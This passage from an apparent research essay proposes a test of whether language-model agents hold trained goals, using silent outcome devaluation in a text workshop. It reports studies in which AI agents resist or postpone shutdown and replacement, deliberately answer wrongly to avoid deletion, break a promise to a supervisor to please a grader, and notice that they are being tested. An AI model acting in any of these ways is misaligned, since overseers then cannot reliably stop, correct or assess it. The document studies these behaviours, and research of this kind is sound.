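Newer models have since replaced the ones METR tested. Among the 2026 models, Biyani and colleagues found agents that confirmed a stop message was genuine and still carried on. This happened in about 0.9% of all tests in the developer conversations and less often in the other two settings. Unfinished work, rather than doubt about the sender, can explain these cases. For example, Kimi K3 postponed a shutdown it had verified because its repair was complete but not yet submitted. It was pursuing a goal from the prompt, so its behavior doesn't show that training gave the model a goal of its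 own. In some of the failures in the developer conversations, the agent agreed to stop but chose the command for postponing.

*SurvAIval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested agents without a clear order. In its 142 scenarios, a simulated user told an agent about a problem, the agent discovered that the solution would shut down, replace or restrict it, and the user left the decision to the agent. Across fifteen models, agents acted to protect themselves in 26.4% of runs, ranging from 4% for Gemini 4 Argon to 64% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Yet Gemini 3.1 Pro failed to stop in at most 1.1% of Biyani and colleagues' tests with signed messages. The tasks and scoring differed, but a model's obedience to a clear order is evidently a poor guide to what it does when it can choose.

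Zhang and colleagues also changed what was at stake. When the agent faced restriction instead of permanent deletion, cases where it cited its own fate fell from 10% to 3% of runs, while cases where it cited its task stayed at 12%. When the work was less likely to fail without the agent, the task cases fell to about 6% and the cases about its own fate did not change. A devaluation test is designed to detect this kind of selective change. However, the agents' stated reasons may not be their real ones, and Gemini 3.1 Pro hardly responded to any of the changes.

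Another comparison doesn't rely on stated reasons. Agents took a short knowledge test. When a high score would lead to their replacement and the deletion of their weights, they deliberately gave wrong answers in 24% of runs, compared with 5% when the score had no such consequence. Nobody had asked for wrong answers, so obedience doesn't explain the difference. But the agents might have been continuing a familiar story about a machine that fears deletion.

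Some of the resistance that Zhang and colleagues counted as self-preservation had little to do with preserving the agent. Agents asked to uninstall themselves and delete their memory resisted in 10% of runs, but in 54% when that memory held the only copy of a free clinic's notes. The same kind of resistance to a cost cut was at least as common when the cut threatened an ordinary tool (64%) as when it threatened the agent (51%). A test that devalued only the agent's survival would not remove the reason for much of this behaviour.

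## Building a test that instruction-following alone does not pass

An agent that only follows instructions will pass any devaluation test in which one sentence both lowers the outcome's value and hints at the right response. To make such an agent fail, experimenters need a goal that no prompt states and a way to devalue the outcome without announcing it. They also need to compare the trained agent with a copy that has only read about the training.

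The plan that Schulz and Scheuber published in November 2026 contains all of these parts, and its test gives no feedback from which the agent could learn. It is still a proposal, and they meant it to address a different question, whether compulsive behaviour in people comes from weak goal-directed control or from excessively strong habits. It also leaves many practical choices open, and other experiments on language models suggest how to make them.

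### A goal that no prompt mentions

Suppose an agent is in a text-based workshop. A brass lever drops an object called a plim into a tray, and a wooden lever drops one called a tov. The agent can put the object into a chute or leave it. Each object put into the chute earns a reward of 1, and every action except waiting carries a penalty of 0.1. The prompt describes the room and lists the possible actions, but it includes no request for plims or tovs. The agent never reads the rewards, which the training software uses to adjust the model's weights so that actions with higher rewards become more likely.

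The experimenters offer one lever at a time, so that the agent practises both equally. They stop training one copy soon after it pulls both levers reliably, and train an identical copy for much longer. Schulz and Scheuber include both copies because a habit should appear only after long training.

The made-up names keep out associations from elsewhere. Arghal and colleagues studied an agent that pursued useless keys, perhaps because keys matter in games, and coins and gold also appear often in models' training text. Jose and Stastny (2026) give another reason to avoid familiar outcomes. In *Shallow Beliefs*, they trained a model on about 56,000 invented documents that presented reward hacking (exploiting flaws in the scoring to earn reward) as acceptable. When they questioned the model afterward, it endorsed reward hacking, even under challenge.

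Jose and Stastny next rewarded the model for reward hacking. Models that learn to reward-hack often start to misbehave in other ways, and the documents should have prevented this. Instead, the model's misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across training runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models that had not seen the documents. But when the documents linked reward hacking to particular ethical stances that the model didn't already associate with it, later training did bring out those stances. New associations seem easier to control than old ones, which is a reason to use plims rather than gold.

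*Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity* shows that rewards can control arbitrary responses even in a very small model. In its game, the model enters a named room and answers A or B twice. Eight copies of the model each played eight times per update for 64 updates, and they gave the rewarded pair of answers in 4,039 of 4,096 plays. The researcher had already taught the model this pair by example, so the rewards mainly maintained an existing response. The game also has no visible outcome between the answer and the reward, so there is nothing to devalue. In the workshop, the plim is that outcome. The agent gets a plim by pulling the lever and benefits only when it puts the plim in the chute, as a rat gets a pellet by pressing a lever and benefits only by eating it.

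### Checking knowledge on a spare copy

As with people, experimenters need to check whether the model knows which action leads to which outcome before they devalue an outcome. They can question a copy of the model and then discard it, so the questions don't alert the agent that takes the test.

They could tell the spare copy that the chute accepts only tovs today and let it choose a lever. The copy can follow this rule only if it knows which lever brings tovs, so its obedience does not undermine a check of that knowledge. Direct questions alone would not be enough, because Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found that models could accurately state facts trained into them when asked but did not always use those facts in a task.

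The answer also affects how to interpret an agent that keeps pulling for worthless plims. Schulz and Scheuber attribute this persistence to weak goal-directed control if the agent knows little about the outcomes and persists equally after brief and long training, and to a strong habit if it knows the outcomes and persists only after long training.

### Devaluing plims without saying so

For silent devaluation, Schulz and Scheuber suggest setting the outcome's reward to zero in a separate phase. The agent's behavior during this phase matters a great deal, because the training may act on the lever pull instead of on the plim.

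The training rule in *Prior Action Control* shows why. It compares each play's reward with the average of the other seven plays in the same update, and raises or lowers the probability of the answers in proportion to:

*r* − (sum of the other seven rewards) / 7

Suppose the levers are still available and the small costs are negligible. If all eight plays bring plims that earn nothing, each play's reward equals the average of the other seven, so the agent learns nothing. If four plays bring plims worth 0 and four bring tovs worth 1, each plim play scores 0 − 4/7 = −0.57 and each tov play scores 1 − 3/7 = 0.57. The agent will then pull the brass lever less often, but only because the training penalised the pull itself, without the agent having to connect the lever with plims.

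Adams and Dickinson avoided this problem by making their rats ill away from the lever. The workshop equivalent is to remove both levers and let plims and tovs appear in the tray on their own. The agent decides whether to put each one in the chute. A tov still earns 1 and a plim now earns nothing, but each use of the chute subtracts 0.1, so the agent does better by leaving plims in the tray. Without that deduction, it would have no reason to stop putting them in the chute.

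If the levers then return and the agent pulls the brass one less, it has probably combined two things it learned separately, that the lever brings plims and that plims are not worth having. The phase without levers could also make the agent reluctant to act in general, because the same weights govern every action, and the tovs control for this. Half of the copies should have tovs devalued instead, in case one lever or name happens to be more attractive. The room should otherwise look the same throughout, since an agent might treat the phase without levers as a separate situation, as the simulated animals of Garrett and colleagues did.

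### Stating a fact about value

Other copies of the trained agent skip the silent phase and read a statement such as "Plims no longer have any value." The statement mentions neither the levers nor what to do, so even an agent that takes it as a hint has to use what it knows about the levers to act on it.

Højmark and colleagues took similar care with facts in the closest existing experiment, which tested whether models act to please the automatic grader that scores them in training. They wrote thousands of documents, such as news articles and internal memos, that described what the grader rewarded and what OpenAI's leadership wanted, but not how models behaved. They trained one copy of a model on documents in which the grader rewarded finishing the task and the leadership wanted honesty. They trained another copy on documents in which the grader rewarded honesty and the leadership wanted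 the task finished.

The models then had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool they needed to finish a programming task. A version of OpenAI's o3 from late in its training broke the promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% if it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%.

The prompt didn't tell the models what the grader wanted, so they can't have been obeying a statement in it. The documents changed which action would earn the grader's approval but not what that approval was worth, so this was not strictly a devaluation. A devaluation test could use the same method by training a copy of the model on documents reporting that the value of plims has collapsed. This would devalue plims in words without including those words in the test.

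Højmark and colleagues also put the conflicting preferences directly in the prompt, and the effect depended on where the preferences appeared. The o3 versions responded most to preferences in the user's message, while the newer GPT-5.5 responded more to those in the developer's instructions. The workshop experiment should therefore place the same statement in the developer's instructions, in the user's message and on a price list in the room. An agent that is only obeying should respond most to the source that has authority to give it orders, while an agent that uses the fact should respond most to the source most likely to be right about what plims are worth. These predictions differ when the user admits to guessing and the price list is official.

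Another group of copies should read that plims have become more valuable. An agent that treats any interruption as a signal to stop would pull less after this message too. An obedient agent might well pull more, so this condition rules out only a crude reaction to new messages. It also needs room for an increase, because a rate near 100% can barely rise. Højmark and colleagues reduce this problem by comparing log-odds:

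log-odds = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*))

On this scale, a rise from 95% to 98% is as large as one from 50% to 72%. Starting from a moderate rate is still safer, because rare failures to pull are hard to count.

### Starting the test in a fresh conversation

The test begins in a new conversation, so the agent cannot see its earlier lever pulls. In the goal-drift experiments, agents seemed to continue patterns in their own earlier replies, and a long record of pulls could likewise lead an agent to keep pulling. *Prior Action Control* takes the same approach, carrying only a copy's weights into the next task.

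For silent devaluation, the new prompt shows a lever and the option to wait but doesn't mention plims, so the agent has to remember what the lever brings. For instructed devaluation, the statement about plims has to be in the conversation, or it would have no effect. In both versions, a lid covers the tray, so the agent can't see what a pull delivers.

Experimenters can read the probability of each action directly from a language model, as *Prior Action Control* does, which they can't do with rats or people. They then need only the agent's first decision, before it has pulled a lever or read any consequence. This is harder with agents that write out their reasoning before they act, because the probability depends on what they have just written, so experimenters need many separate conversations to estimate it.

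### A copy that has only read about the training

Even a selective drop after silent devaluation could be extrapolation from training text, because information about the experiment's history might be enough for a model to produce the expected result. Schulz and Scheuber test this with a told copy, a copy of the model from before the training that reads about the training instead of undergoing it.

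In the workshop, the told copy would read a log of lever pulls, objects and rewards. In the comparison with silent devaluation, the log would include the phase in which plims stopped earning anything, without summarizing the change. In the comparison with instructed devaluation, the log would end before that phase, and the copy would read the same statement as the trained agent. The log would stay in the conversation during the test.

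If the told copy also pulls the brass lever less, reading was enough to produce the same change as training, so the experiment can't distinguish between a goal learned from rewards and a response to a description. The trained agent may still have a goal, because the two could behave alike for different reasons. If the told copy keeps pulling, training had an effect that the description did not.

A told copy might also keep pulling because it can't use a long log. This is a real possibility with small models, which are the cheapest to train. The experimenters should therefore first give the copy a log from an unrelated task, such as one in which buttons open cupboards, and check that it uses the log to choose. If it fails, they can't learn anything about the trained agent from its behaviour in the workshop. Even if it passes, a mismatch between the copy and the trained agent is limited evidence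 because, as Schulz and Scheuber accept, reading a history and training on it may affect a model differently.

These checks are not yet common. Schulz and Scheuber examined 43 studies that described machines in psychiatric terms or produced comparable states in them, and found that none used a told copy.

### Asking other models to predict the result

When text in the conversation causes a change, other models can read that text too. Schulz and Scheuber would ask at least two models from other developers to forecast the result, once for a person who had read the text and once for a model. A copy of the agent would be a poor choice of forecaster, because it might be right only because it has the same weights, or wrong only because it is bad at predicting itself. The experimenters decide in advance how close a forecast must come to the result, vary the wording and ask whether the forecasters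 know the study.

Schulz and Scheuber tried this on the anxiety questionnaire experiment with GPT-4. Three models from other developers predicted the rise in GPT-4's scores and the size of the fall after it read a relaxation text. The forecasts missed two results. GPT-4's scores had originally also fallen after it read a vacuum-cleaner manual, but this did not happen in new runs. Claude Sonnet 4.5's scores fell further after the relaxation text than any of the models predicted, and this result did hold up.

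If the forecast is correct, we can't tell from the result whether the agent has a state or goal or is just continuing the text. A wrong forecast is a reason to look inside the model, but it doesn't by itself show that the agent has a goal, because the forecaster may have misjudged the effect of some wording.

In the workshop, forecasters would surely predict that an agent told plims are worthless will pull the brass lever less. Schulz and Scheuber expect that the forecasters might also predict stronger persistence after longer training, because psychologists have written so much about habits. Silent devaluation has no announcement to show the forecasters. They could read a summary of the training, but a correct forecast would then show only that an observer can predict the experiment, so the silent version needs the told copy instead of forecasters.

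### Changing the model and leaving the prompt alone

If experimenters change something inside the model between two runs of an agent but keep the text the same, the text can't explain a difference in behavior. In *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, Berg and Kaiser (2026) tested whether a value introduced this way affects a choice.

Berg and Kaiser had models write about visits to two places with meaningless names, such as Zone K7 and Zone M2. They identified a direction in each model's internal activity that separated passages about pleasant and unpleasant feelings. The model then processed its own text again, and while it processed the visits to one zone, they pushed its activity toward either the pleasant or the unpleasant side. They stopped pushing before they asked the model which zone it wanted to continue in, so the conditions differed only in the results the model had stored while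 processing the visits.

In five of the seven models, a more positive push made the model more likely to choose that zone, and a more negative one made it less likely. Pushes in random directions had much smaller effects. When Berg and Kaiser asked which zone the model would rather avoid, the effect reversed.

The workshop experiment could use the same technique on passages about plims. If the agent then pulled the brass lever less, it would have connected the lever to plims and acted on their new value without having read anything about the change. The agent would also get no extra training, so the experimenters couldn't have accidentally trained it to pull the lever less.

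This would still not show whether the agent wanted plims for itself. In three models that Berg and Kaiser tested, the push worked about equally well when the passages described visits by someone called Maya. It also changed the models' predictions for someone called Sam, who had visited neither zone. The models seem to have treated the zone as good or bad for anyone. A model only working out what a character would choose could produce the same results. *Do bots feel bad?* raises a similar objection to several studies of pleasure and pain in models, whose results could also come from role-play or from judgements about what is good.

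Pushing a model's activity along a direction also doesn't show that the model normally relies on that direction. In the maze experiments of *Same Outcome, Different Readout*, a wind would carry the agent to a good or a bad square. Pushing the model's activity along a direction for good and bad outcomes changed 3.8% of the agent's actions, while announcing a bad outcome changed about 41%. Removing the direction barely reduced the difference between the agent's responses to good and bad announcements. After reward training in the maze, removing such directions at three points in the model reduced this difference by 19%, compared with 2% before training. Experimenters should therefore try removing a signal as well as adding one.

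Schulz and Scheuber's internal test is to switch off the pathway that links a cue directly to a response. If an agent keeps pulling out of habit, switching off the pathway should make it sensitive to the plim's value again. If it keeps pulling because its knowledge of outcomes is weak, switching off the pathway should not restore that sensitivity. They consider this the most informative part of their plan because the prompt stays the same.

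It is also the part experimenters can least rely on having, because it requires telling the habit pathway apart from the rest of the model. In current models these functions usually overlap. *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (2026) describes neurons that may be specifically related to reward, but presents its experiments on switching them off as preliminary. The method that finds these neurons might pick out different ones if it were trained on different data. If experimenters can't separate the pathways, they have to rely on the silent version and the told copy.

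### Three possible results

The invented rates below show how often each copy pulls the lever for tovs, which keep their value, and for plims, which the experimenters have devalued. The told copy has already passed the test with the unrelated log. Sensitivity is the difference between the two rates in percentage points.

| Result | Copy | Silent: tovs and plims | Sensitivity | Instructed: tovs and plims | Sensitivity |
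|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the trained agent responds to the silent change | Trained agent | 80% and 25% | 55 | 82% and 20% | 62 |
| | Told copy | 78% and 70% | 8 | 80% and 19% | 61 |
| Both respond to the silent change | Trained agent | 80% and 25% | 55 | 82% and 20% | 62 |
| | Told copy | 77% and 24% | 53 | 80% and 19% | 61 |
| Only the told copy responds to the silent change | Trained agent | 81% and 76% | 5 | 82% and 20% | 62 |
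| | Told copy | 77% and 24% | 53 | 80% and 19% | 61 |

To find out what the training added, subtract the told copy's sensitivity from the trained agent's. This gives a difference of differences. For the silent version of the first result, it is:

(80 − 25) − (78 − 70) = 55 − 8 = 47

The difference is 2 for the second result and −48 for the third. For instructed devaluation it is 62 − 61 = 1 in all three results, so an experimenter who only told the agents that plims were worthless could not distinguish them.

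Instruction-following alone can't produce the first result. The trained agent had no request for plims and no announcement to obey, and the told copy did not behave the same way after reading the history. The agent's pulling appears to depend on a value it learned for plims through training. A character that the rewards strengthened could still be responsible. Schulz and Scheuber would test this possibility by telling an untrained copy to act as that character, or by removing the internal feature associated with it.

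In the second result, the trained agent behaves exactly as it did in the first, but reading the log had almost the same effect as training. The experiment therefore can't show that the agent learned anything beyond what a description supplies. Without the told copy, the second result would look like equally good evidence of a goal.

In the third result, the trained agent stops when it reads the announcement but not after the silent change. We would expect this if it pulled the lever out of habit and stopped out of obedience. Before accepting that explanation, the experimenters should offer free plims to a spare copy of the agent. If the copy still puts them in the chute, the silent phase failed to devalue them, and the test can't show whether the agent was acting out of habit. If the copy leaves them but keeps pulling the lever, habit is more likely, especially if only the copy with long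 training does so. The agent may also be treating the room with levers as a separate situation.

A single trained copy can produce thousands of conversations, but they all reflect one training run, so *Prior Action Control* counts each pair of copies as one observation. In its main comparison, all eight pairs showed effects in the same direction. If each direction were equally likely, the probability of this would be 2 / 2⁸, or about 0.8%. The workshop experiment would need a similar number of separately trained agents, each with its own comparison copies.

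### What can go wrong

The silent phase may still train away the lever pull, even with the levers out of sight. If the agent learns to do nothing whenever it reads about the workshop, it will pull less for both plims and tovs, so the experimenters can detect this by checking the tov results. It is harder to detect an effect specific to plims. During training, the agent often read about a plim just after pulling the brass lever, so learning to leave plims could directly weaken that pull. To check for this, the experimenters could teach a new copy of the agent that plims are worthless before it learns which lever delivers them. The copy would learn about the levers by watching, without pulling either one or earning any reward. If it then avoided the brass lever, it would have to be using its knowledge of plims, because it would have no earlier pull to weaken.

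The agent may detect that it is being tested. When Højmark and colleagues stated the conflicting preferences of a grader and two other authorities in the user's message, GPT-5.5 normally favoured the grader's preference. A line suggesting that the task contained a subtle bug reversed this, and the grader's advantage over the other two fell from 19 and 40 percentage points to −9 and −5. On another task, GPT-5.5's reasoning raised the possibility that the stated preference was a trap.

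Making the statement less prominent does not easily solve the problem. Without an explicit reminder to consider the preferences, the models often ignored them and just wrote the code. The versions with preferences in the prompt also did not show the increase during o3's training that the document experiments had found. Højmark and colleagues attribute the missing increase to the models' awareness of being tested, but this explanation assumes that the document experiments gave the right answer. They also note that the later version of o3 was worse at following instructions in general. Silent devaluation removes the suspicious statement, but a capable model might still notice that the workshop is artificial, or even that someone has changed its beliefs.

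The test prompt may also reveal the answer. If it describes the brass lever as the plim lever, an agent can connect an announcement about plims with that lever without having learned anything. To check for this, the experimenters can give the prompt and the announcement to a copy of the agent that has neither trained in the workshop nor read about it. This copy should have no preference between the levers. If it avoids the brass one, the experimenters need to rewrite the prompt.

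Finally, the agent may recognise the experiment from its training text. Many psychology textbooks describe levers, pellets and worthless outcomes, and report that a well-trained rat keeps pressing. Made-up names don't hide this structure, so the experimenters could replace the levers with file names or routes through a building, and compare the results across several such versions. They can also ask a spare copy of the agent what the task reminds it of. If the copy describes outcome devaluation, the trained agent may be reproducing the result it has read about. Other answers don't rule this out, because the agent may recognise the pattern without being able to name it.
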